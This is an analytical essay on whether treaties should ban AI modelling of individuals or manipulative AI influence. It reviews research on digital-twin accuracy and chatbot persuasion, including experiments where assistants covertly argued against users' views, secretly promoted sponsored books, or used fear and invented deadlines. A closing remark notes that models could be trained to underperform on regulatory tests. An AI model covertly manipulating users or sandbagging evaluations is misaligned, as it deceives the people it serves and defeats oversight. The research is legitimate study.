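If the environment includes a person, an agent that could lead them to many distant outcomes would contain a model of them, even if its developers didn't intend to build one. The theorem doesn't apply to the hand-written rule, which had only one goal. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain a model.

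The proof assumes that the agent can see everything relevant, that the environment's rules never change, and that every situation can be reached from every other. People don't fit these assumptions, because they have private thoughts, they change, and they can't go back to never having heard an argument. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to environments the agent sees only in part. A proof about actual people is still a long way off.

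### What would settle it

A ban on modelling individuals makes sense if such models give their owners much more power to steer people than testing messages on strangers would. The work needed to get from prediction to steering, especially the experiments on people, would also have to be cheap or easy to hide. Otherwise states could regulate the experiments without restricting prediction.

The case for an influence ban depends on a predictor being harmless until someone takes a further step that a law can identify, such as sending people manipulative messages. Performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts, challenges this assumption because a feed can steer its users even if its owner cares only about accuracy. A ban that requires intent to steer would not cover such a feed. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act covers effects as well as intent, but only if the technique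 is manipulative and the harm is significant.

People can accept that prediction leads to steering and still oppose any treaty if the effects are weak outside the laboratory or national regulators can deal with them.

Dezfouli and colleagues showed that a good predictor can be enough to steer people, and the hand-written rule showed that it isn't always necessary. What is missing is a comparison of the two approaches on the same people, with a decision they care about. A pharmacy chain could run one by randomly dividing its patients into five groups:

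- The first group gets the ordinary reminder.
- The second gets whichever message did best in trials on other patients.
- The third gets the message that did best with the digital twins as a whole, without any trial on people.
- The fourth gets the message chosen by each patient's own twin.
- The fifth gets a message chosen by some other patient's twin.

The pharmacy would then count how many patients in each group collected their tablets. If about half normally do, it would need roughly 10,000 patients per group to detect a difference of 2 percentage points reliably. CVS says it has responses from more than 400,000 people, so this is feasible.

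If patients did much better with a message from their own twin than with one from a stranger's twin or the one from the trials, knowing the individual would make steering much more effective, and the case for a modelling ban would be much stronger. It would be stronger still if twins based on long interviews produced more effective messages than twins based on seven survey answers. If the message from the trials worked just as well, a modelling ban would prohibit a lot of useful software without preventing most of the steering. The third group would show whether twins can replace experiments on people. If they can, an influence ban would have one fewer step to regulate.

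An ethics committee might approve this for honest reminders but wouldn't for scams, and knowing someone's private weaknesses may help a scammer much more than a pharmacist.

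## How accurately AI predicts a particular person

A model of a person is useful for steering them only if it predicts them well. The best digital twins, AI models of particular people, now predict people's opinions fairly well. They are much worse at predicting what people do, or how they answer questions unlike those in the twin's data, and are often little better than a guess that ignores the individual.

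### Measuring accuracy

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the person's. On rating scales, researchers usually give partial credit. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the prediction is off by one-sixth of the scale's range and scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83.

People also disagree with themselves. Someone who takes the same survey two weeks later will change some of their answers, so researchers often divide the model's raw agreement by the person's own consistency on a retest. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, did this for a public dataset designed for building digital twins. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and much else, which took each person nearly two and a half hours. They then gave a language model most of each person's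 answers and had it predict the rest, mainly responses to classic experiments on judgement and to product prices. The twins scored 71.7 percent, while the people themselves scored 81.7 percent on the retest:

71.7 / 81.7 = 0.88

The twins therefore reached about 88 percent of the human benchmark. That sounds impressive until you do the same calculation for random guessing, which scored 59.2 percent, or 72 percent of the benchmark. It is more informative to start the scale at chance:

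(71.7 − 59.2) / (81.7 − 59.2) = 0.56

On this scale, the twins got a little over halfway from random guessing to the person's own consistency.

Neither measure shows whether a model can tell people apart. Suppose that 90 out of 100 patients collect their tablets. A model that predicts "yes" for everyone is 90 percent accurate, but it misses all ten patients the pharmacy needs to reach. Correlation across people reveals this failure. It is close to 1 if the people with the highest predicted scores actually score highest, and 0 if the predictions contain no information about how people differ.

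### The Stanford twins

The best-known figure in this field, 85 percent, comes from the Stanford study that preceded Simile. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is the share of people's survey answers that their AI twins matched, divided by the share that people themselves repeated when retested. If people repeat about 80 percent of their answers, the twins matched about 68 percent. Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* misread the figure when it reported that people's answers and their twins' were "85 percent identical".

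Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, revised the study in November 2026, using Claude Opus 5.5 in place of the older GPT-4o. They also dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The remaining 150 came from the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about Americans' lives and attitudes. For the 1,052 people they had interviewed, exact matches were as follows:

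| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using demographic details improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over guessing the most common answer. Using interview and survey answers together improved it by 13.5 points, two-thirds of the way to how consistently people repeat their own answers. This gain reflects real knowledge of individuals, since twins built from both sources matched their own person on 73 percent of answers and a generic simulation with no personal information on 64 percent. Twins built only from demographics were closer to the generic simulation, matching it on 75 percent of answers and the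 person on 61 percent.

Some of this knowledge is fairly mundane. The interview contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. If someone says they are a full-time student, for example, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. The Scientific American reporter's twin correctly guessed that his family had dogs when he was a child, but it also made up an embarrassing fall onto a table of snacks at a college party.

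When the researchers randomly deleted 80 percent of each interview transcript, the twins' accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. A ban that applied only to long, detailed records of a person would therefore miss shorter records that allow nearly as accurate predictions.

Predicting a person's answer did not require a language model when other people had already answered the same question. Gradient-boosted decision trees, an ordinary statistical method, were trained on those people's answers and scored 72.6 percent, practically the same as the combined twins. The language model's advantage is that it can attempt a question nobody has answered yet.

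Three of the researchers co-founded Simile and another holds shares in it, though they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed. Simile advertises accuracy of 85 to 99 percent, which is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate it would be to always guess the most common answer.

### Questions the twins had not seen before

In a harder test, described in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and sharing misinformation. They compared people's responses with those of their digital twins on 164 outcomes. Twins with each person's full data scored 0.748, and twins with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference that could be due to chance. The same language model scored 0.734 with no personal information,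 and random guessing scored 0.629.

Partial credit explains much of this. If people's true answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always answers 0.5 misses by 0.25 on average, so it scores 0.75 without any information about anyone. The twins' answers were similarly safe. They varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of the model with no personal data than to those of the people the twins represented.

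The full data helped tell people apart, but only a little. The average correlation across people was 0.20 with the full data, compared with 0.15 for demographics and 0.08 for the model alone. Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can improve while accuracy doesn't. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins answer 3 for both, while twins with full data answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are wrong by one point for each person, but the twins with full data get the order right. That makes their answers much more useful to a company that wants to find its most anxious customers.

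A correlation of 0.20 is still weak. It means that a simple linear prediction could account for 4 percent of the differences between people (0.20 squared). Changing the language model had little effect, and the best version reached 0.23.

Results from Germany are much better. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey not designed for this purpose. They used up to 766 answers per person to predict another 183. In one comparison, accuracy was about 65 percent with no personal data, 71 percent with demographics and 76 percent with all the personal data. Their best twins reached 78.8 percent, and the highest correlation across people was 0.59. The models were free to download and small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

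These results most likely differ because some studies asked new questions that were closer to the old ones. Kinzinger and Hartmann chose their test questions at random from the same survey that supplied the twins' data, and facts about someone's job, income and migration history narrow down many other answers. Peng and colleagues asked about things that the original survey had barely touched. The Stanford test falls in between. A company with broad records on its customers can therefore fill in gaps about them quite well, but the same records may do little to help predict how each customer will react to something new.

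Social media posts seem to be a poorer source. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models people's Facebook posts and asked them to answer a personality questionnaire as each person would. Predictions based on the posts were not consistently more accurate than population averages, and the models often did badly on people with unusually high or low scores, whom a manipulator might most want to find. However, the models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are now old.

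### Predicting behaviour

The Stanford twins' advantage disappeared when people played for money. In games about sharing, trust and cooperation, the combined twins' predictions were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.28 when the average choice was used as the prediction for everyone, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 two weeks later. The twins tended to make more selfishly rational choices than people did, even when given a person's two-hour life story.

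The Twin-2K-500 twins had a related problem because they made fewer mistakes than the people they modeled. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would take a vaccine with a 5 percent chance of killing them to avoid a flu with a 10 percent chance of killing them. About 45 percent of people refused, but only 4 percent of their twins did. Another question was designed to mislead people about the number of African countries in the United Nations, and nearly 99 percent of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. An influence system that relied on these twins would underestimate the mistakes it was designed to exploit.

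Even when digital twins reproduce an average effect, they may predict almost none of the differences between individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500 in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* In one experiment, describing the same options as gains or as losses changed people's preferences by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins' by 0.94. But among people who saw the same description, the correlation between their answers and their twins' was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028.

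Wang and colleagues then asked whether twins could rescue a study that had recruited only 90 percent of its intended participants. Even with unlimited twins, the squared correlation would have to exceed the missing share:

r² > 1 − 0.9, so r > 0.32

The best correlation in any of the 12 experiments was 0.26. In another test, about how Democrats and Republicans view each other, GPT-5.4's average correlation was only 0.22, even though knowing a person's party should help a lot with prediction there.

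A pharmacy that tested its reminders on such twins might find the wording that works best on average, but it would learn very little about which patients to send it to. Choosing a different message for each patient is harder still, because the twin has to predict how that patient's response would differ between messages.

### Training on behaviour

These failures may come partly from how companies train their models. A base model has only learned to continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and gives correct answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested both kinds of model on Psych-201, a collection of about 26 million responses by 208,021 people in psychology experiments. Base models predicted people better in almost every comparison. Newer base models did better than older ones,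 but post-training also worsened their predictions more. For Alibaba's Qwen models, the loss rose from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

The losses are small but make sense, since training a model to reason correctly could easily stop it from making the mistakes people make. A company's most capable assistant therefore isn't necessarily its best predictor of people. Adding facts about the participant, such as age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores, made almost no difference to any of the models.

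Training on behaviour makes more difference. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on an earlier collection, Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments on subjects such as gambling, memory and learning. They used data from 90 percent of the participants for training and tested the resulting model, Centaur, on the rest.

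The researchers measured Centaur's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice a person actually made. Its error averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for psychologists' specialised models. These averages correspond to typically giving a person's actual choice a 64 percent chance for Centaur, 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the specialised models. Centaur also did better on experiments that differed from its training data, including one with three options instead of two and one with a new story about magic carpets.

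Centaur predicts someone's next choice from their earlier choices in the same experiment, much like the network that Dezfouli and colleagues used to steer people in their game with two squares. Centaur's success therefore doesn't show that it has a detailed picture of any individual. When Peng and colleagues used Centaur to build digital twins from survey answers, it did worse than GPT-4.1, though they thought its older base model or their formatting might be the cause.

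### Behaviour logs

Park and colleagues suggest adding observed behaviour to what people report about themselves. A log of someone's computer use has some clear advantages over an interview. It records what they did last night, including things they would not admit or have forgotten, and shows them in the same situation hundreds of times. It can also record how they responded to particular messages, which is the information an influence system needs most.

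Researchers have started to build systems that predict a particular person's behavior. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a model that takes screenshots as input and generates guesses about the user, each with a confidence score. One guess might be that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) describes a system that tries to predict what a person will do next. In one example, someone was switching between a cricket match and charts of an AI training run. One prediction was correct that they would watch the match and then check the charts. It also had them scroll through YouTube comments next, but they went back to the cricket.

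This is impressive, but it mostly concerns habits over the next few minutes. Knowing that someone will return to the cricket doesn't show how they will vote or whether a frightening message would change their mind. Logs covering years, like those social media companies have, could allow better predictions, and trevor's argument about scrolling depends on this. To test it, researchers would have to build two twins of each person, one from logs and one from interviews, and compare how well they predict the same later decisions.

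### What this means for a modelling ban

Part of the capability that a modelling ban targets already exists. An AI system with broad information about someone can predict many of their opinions, including on politics and religion, much more accurately than is possible from their demographics. This matters most for people who fear that governments will use AI to find dissidents. But the best results come from people who completed long interviews or surveys, which would be risky for a dissident, so a government would have to rely on posts, official records or behaviour logs. The evidence suggests that posts are a poor basis for prediction. The German results suggest that broad records could work, but those records were also survey answers that people had chosen to give. Even the best Stanford twins got more than a quarter of answers wrong, though a government willing to punish innocent people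 might accept that error rate.

The evidence that AI can predict how a particular person will behave in a new situation is much weaker, so a ban on such prediction would be mostly preventive. Supporters can reasonably argue that waiting for proof could take too long, because treaties take years to negotiate and Centaur improved a lot with modest retraining. But they would be asking hospitals and companies to give up useful software now because of what it may be able to do later.

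In a good test, researchers would record their twins' predictions in advance for something that matters, such as which patients will stop taking their tablets over the next six months. The predictions would have to be more accurate than those based on demographics and those from an ordinary statistical model that used the same records. A correlation across people of 0.5 or more, on behaviour unlike anything in the twins' data, would be a large improvement on the 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found. To show that twins can also help steer individuals, researchers would still need a trial like the five-group pharmacy one, which compares messages chosen using a patient's own twin with messages chosen using a stranger's.

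## How far AI changes what people believe and do

An AI system can change someone's mind without an accurate model of them. In most experiments on AI persuasion, the chatbot starts with almost no information about the person, yet it persuades them better than skilled humans do. It is less certain how often people have persuasive conversations with chatbots when nobody is paying them to.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

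*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 76,977 responses from British adults. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted about nine minutes on average. People typically moved about 9 points further towards the chatbot's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

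Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. OpenAI's changes in the later stages of training therefore affected persuasiveness more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

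The researchers also deliberately made models more persuasive. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would persuade a person. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o.

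In the experiment described in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, fine-tuning a small model on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations had no detectable effect on its persuasiveness. The model became more persuasive when a copy of GPT-4o chose its replies. Hackenburg's statement that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems" is therefore slightly misleading. An open model could probably choose the replies by now, but the persuader in this experiment depended on a model that only OpenAI could run.

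The instructions given to a model also affected how persuasive it was. Models told to offer facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques from psychology, including moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values), did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

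When the newer GPT-4o had instructions to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making so many claims, since a model that researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive.

Telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to newer models and measured the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side. The instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. Citing sources and numbers was not clearly associated with persuasion, but urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, was strongly associated with it. This strong association may arise because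 a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already starting to agree.

### Does it beat skilled people?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI against people who are good at persuading. British participants typed to a partner for about 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell them whether it was a person or a machine. This table shows how many points each group of humans moved them, and how much further AI did:

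| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved by about 1 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

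The AI's lead came from how much it could write. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The limits on length and speed reduced the AI's effect by about 4 points out of 14, or 30 percent. A loss that small could have gone undetected in the debunking study with shorter replies.

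AI also raised more money than professional canvassers, though the amounts were small. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After each conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The conversations were typed, which probably suits a language model better than people who talk for a living, so this doesn't show that AI would raise more than canvassers in person.

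Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers asked people about the political issues again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading matters less if a campaign can talk to voters in the week before they vote, or talk to them more than once.

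### Advertisements and elections

AI also seems to persuade people more than advertising, which is how campaigns reach most voters. Chen and colleagues showed some Americans a video advertisement of up to a minute arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. The advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for a conversation with a chatbot. The conversations took more of people's attention, with over 600 words from the chatbot alone, so the advertisement may have been just as persuasive per minute.

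Of the four models the study tested in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, 11.8. The study reports one conversation, out of nearly 4,800, in which the model refused to argue for its assigned side. All four models are now more than a year old.

People's opinions of famous candidates seem to be harder to change. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues during three elections. Two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the following year, similar chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Perhaps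 Americans had firmer views because they already knew a lot about the candidates, but the experiments weren't designed to test that.

Everyone in those experiments knew they were talking to an AI, so a chatbot can influence a vote without posing as a human, but only if the voter stays and talks to it.

### Does it work in ordinary use?

Velez and colleagues ran an eight-week experiment on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Beforehand, 3,160 registered voters used an assistant resembling ChatGPT for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then secretly instructed some people's assistants to argue against that person's view whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

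The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the question had been on a ballot, the covert persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, an effect that could be due to chance, and the open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

The covert persuader rarely had an opportunity to discuss basic income. The researchers had chosen the topic because it is relevant to jobs, money and AI itself, but after five weeks only a third of the users had encountered it. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the home page, 40 percent of users never encountered it.

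Missed opportunities explain only part of the gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who got at least one argument by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had changed as much as people did after the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18, about five times what the researchers found. The arguments people did get were short, with a median per conversation of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open version. Their effect may also have faded, since it was larger among people who had an opening in the last day before the final survey.

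A more determined company could have changed people's views more. This assistant raised the subject at most once in a relevant session, and the researchers changed only its instructions, without the special training that made Llama more persuasive. On the other hand, they picked an issue on which people's views should be easy to change, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

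Covert influence works much better when people ask for help with the decision it targets. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book to receive after the study. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. People using an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top chose one 22.4 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. People using a chatbot instructed to promote those books chose one 61.2 percent of the time.

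Warning people and labelling the sponsored books reduced this only to 55.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide what it was doing reduced the figure to 40.7 percent, so concealment weakened the effect here too, but hardly anyone could then identify the books the chatbot had promoted.

It is hard to say that these readers were harmed. They were about as willing as everyone else to keep their book instead of taking a dollar, and most of those who kept it stuck with that choice after learning about the sponsorship. A rule like Article 5, which requires significant harm, would probably allow a shop to use this technique. It would be much more serious if used on someone asking which loan to take or which candidate to vote for. Requests for voting recommendations are still rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that they made up about 0.01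 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

### Is manipulation more effective than argument?

The effect of an influence ban would depend partly on how much the forbidden methods add to the effect of honest argument. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some people read cards that favoured one side of a choice about public policy, investments or food supplements. Others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them to take that side. In one version, it was told to use manipulative techniques, such as frightening people, making them feel guilty or inventing a deadline. In the other, it had the same hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone.

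In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the manipulative version's replies contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8 percent of the other version's. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did, with no detectable difference between them. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions people already leaned towards, but not at reversing them. On supplements, it reversed more opinions than the other version. How often a model tries to manipulate people is therefore a poor guide to how often it succeeds.

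Results also differed between India and the other two countries in nearly all comparisons, so a treaty body could not assume that a system tested in Britain would have the same effect elsewhere.

If AI influences politics mostly through argument, banning manipulation would barely restrict honest campaigners, but it would also leave most of AI's political influence legal. This depends on what counts as argument. Persuasion is supposed to work by means that people can notice and assess, and nobody can assess 37 factual claims in 15 minutes. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A law could address this by requiring accuracy as well as banning manipulation, and the trials with conspiracy theories suggest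 that instructing AI to be accurate limits harmful persuasion.

### Does it help to know the person?

The evidence on personalisation looks contradictory. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West (2025), reports the best-known positive result. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 succeeded 64.4 percent of the time in that study when it had personal information about its opponent, and its odds of persuading someone were 81.2 percent higher than those of a human without such information.

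Other researchers found that personalisation made messages little or no more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that GPT-4's personalised messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached much the same conclusion in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In the 19-model study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalisation, which added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1.

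The results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. The 81.2 percent figure comes from comparing an AI with personal data to a human without it, so some of the advantage may come from the persuader being an AI rather than from the data. The studies that found small or null results compared an AI with personal data to an AI without it, which is the comparison that matters for a modelling ban.

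Conversation also makes advance information less valuable. The simplest of the three methods told the model how strongly the person agreed with the statement and why, which most people would reveal within a message or two. Every chatbot in the study could adapt to what someone said, so the 0.43 points measure only the added benefit of knowing such things beforehand.

This can't explain why personalised one-way messages also did no better than generic ones. The likely reason is that facts such as age and party are a poor guide to what will persuade someone. Such details also barely improved the Stanford twins' predictions.

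A wrong guess about the recipient can also make a message less persuasive than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) describes two studies of charity appeals. Messages matched to the recipient raised more money than generic ones only in the second study, but mismatched messages did worse than generic ones in both. Suppose a matched message gains 2 points over a generic one and a mismatched message loses 3. Personalisation then improves the average result only if the guess is right more than 60 percent of the time, since 2 × 0.6 = 3 × 0.4. A campaign that guesses right about 60 percent of the time would see no average benefit, even though its messages affected individuals.

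People may also dislike a machine that seems to know them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One group's chatbot had access to their earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information. After the first day, people with either kind of personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice. But the first group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to use yet, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off more than any personal information it had. Over the following days, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and became more willing to follow its advice.

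Information about someone's current state might be more useful for persuading them than a profile. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot argued with 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets. Each person had four conversations, and in two of them the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size after each reply. The researchers didn't tell people about this until before the third conversation. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without it. That is a large difference, but the chatbot with the data also had instructions to work out how the person felt and choose a suitable tone. The instructions alone might have helped, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the data.

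None of these chatbots had a good model of the person, such as a digital twin built from a two-hour interview or a record of which messages had persuaded that person before. The experiments show that giving a chatbot a few facts about someone makes it only slightly more persuasive, but they didn't test whether knowing someone well would have a larger effect.

### What the experiments leave out

A chatbot that someone has confided in for a year may influence them in ways that a nine-minute conversation with a stranger can't reveal. *Tailored to you* comes closest to testing this, though its chatbots weren't trying to persuade anyone. After five days, people whose chatbot had a memory and people whose chatbot had no personal information were both less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice than at the start. That could make them more dependent on the chatbot. However, every group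 talked to a chatbot, so the study can't rule out another cause, and people use companion apps for much longer than five days.

Each of these experiments also paired one person with one AI system. On social media, one operator could run hundreds of accounts that seem to agree with one another, and readers would take them for hundreds of separate opinions. Chen and colleagues say that flooding social media with AI-written content could reach far more people than direct conversation. Opposing campaigns might partly cancel each other out, but only if both sides had similar systems.

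The average effect on survey participants is also a poor guide to how much AI could influence a minister, a judge or the engineer who decides whether a new AI system is safe to release. An attacker who needs only one such person can choose whoever seems most susceptible and spend months trying to influence them, with human help. A detailed model of an individual would be worth building for this purpose even if it were useless for advertising.

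Officials may be harder to persuade than most people, or may at least know more about the issues. In the debater experiments, AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Researchers can't ethically try to manipulate officials in secret, so evidence about officials will have to come from volunteers in realistic exercises or from manipulation campaigns that someone detects.

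### Results that would change the argument

The case for a modelling ban would be much stronger if a chatbot with a detailed model of someone persuaded them far more (say, 5 points more) than the same chatbot without it. In that comparison, the chatbot without the model should still be free to ask questions and adapt, since a modelling ban might leave that legal. If a model built from two hours of interviews added no more than the 0.43 points that cruder methods did, the ban would do little to protect ordinary voters, though it might still protect a few important people.

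Supporters of an influence ban need evidence that the prohibited methods do most of the harm. They would have that evidence if manipulative chatbots clearly influenced decisions about money, health or votes more than honest ones did, especially among people who depend on chatbots emotionally. Their treaty would allow an accurate chatbot that disclosed its aims, so the case for the ban would be weaker if such a chatbot could change almost as many votes as a deceptive one.

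Opponents of an international ban can point to the eight-week experiment, which suggests that a company would gain little by secretly persuading its users and might drive some away. That argument would fail if a chatbot trained for covert persuasion had nearly the effect of an open conversation (0.36 standard deviations) without its users noticing. Even the present result is not very reassuring about governments, because a foreign agency posing as a voter's neighbour has no customers to lose and can start the conversation itself.

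## How a treaty could define the prohibited systems

A treaty could define a prohibited AI system by its training data, its score on a test, the techniques it uses on people, its effects on them, or its owner's purpose. Each definition would ban a different set of systems. The clauses below are illustrations that no government has proposed.

| Definition by | Illustrative clause: "Each party shall prohibit ..." |
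|---|---|
| Training data | AI models trained on research in behavioural economics or neuroscience |
| Capability | AI systems that, in agreed tests, predict people's answers 5 percentage points better than demographics allow, or move average opinion by 5 points out of 100 |
| Technique | AI systems that influence people by deceiving them or by exploiting a weakness inferred about the individual |
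| Purpose | AI systems intended to change what people believe or do without their knowledge |
| Effect | AI systems that distort people's decisions and do them significant harm, or probably will |

The training-data clause follows Skladany's list. The effect clause resembles Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, but doesn't require a forbidden technique.

### Six test cases

Suppose a regulator applies each clause to six systems: the digital twins CVS uses to improve its reminders, a feed that recommends videos, a general chatbot with a memory of earlier conversations, a therapy bot that learns what makes its user anxious, a bot that argues for a political candidate, and a military model that predicts what one foreign president would do in a crisis. The last four run on ordinary language models, which were trained on web text that includes plenty of behavioural economics.

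| System | Training data | Capability | Technique | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine-adherence twins | Banned | Depends on the test | Legal if messages are honest | Legal if the aim is obvious | Legal |
| Feed recommender | Legal | Depends on the test | Unclear | Depends on the owner's aim | Depends on the harm |
| General chatbot with memory | Banned | Banned | Legal unless it manipulates | Legal | Unknown before release |
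| Therapy bot | Banned | Banned | Unclear | Legal | Legal if users benefit |
| Political persuasion bot | Banned | Banned | Legal if honest | Legal if open | Probably legal |
| Military model of a foreign leader | Banned | Hard to test | Legal | Legal until someone uses it to steer her | Legal until someone acts on it |

The training-data clause bans the therapy bot but allows the feed, which is trained on clicks rather than textbooks. Drafters could instead forbid training on the behavioural records of identified people. That would cover the feed, but it would also cover the bank's credit score, and it would still not cover an interview pasted into a chatbot. Center for Data Innovation (2026), writing about rules for public web data, argues that policymakers should address harmful uses rather than restrict training inputs. A data rule does have the advantage that developers can check whether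 they comply before they start training.

A capability test measures the ability that supporters of a modelling ban fear. But it works poorly when the person being modelled is a foreign president, who won't fill in a survey and may face only one crisis of the relevant kind, so a correct prediction could be luck. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the agreed tests.

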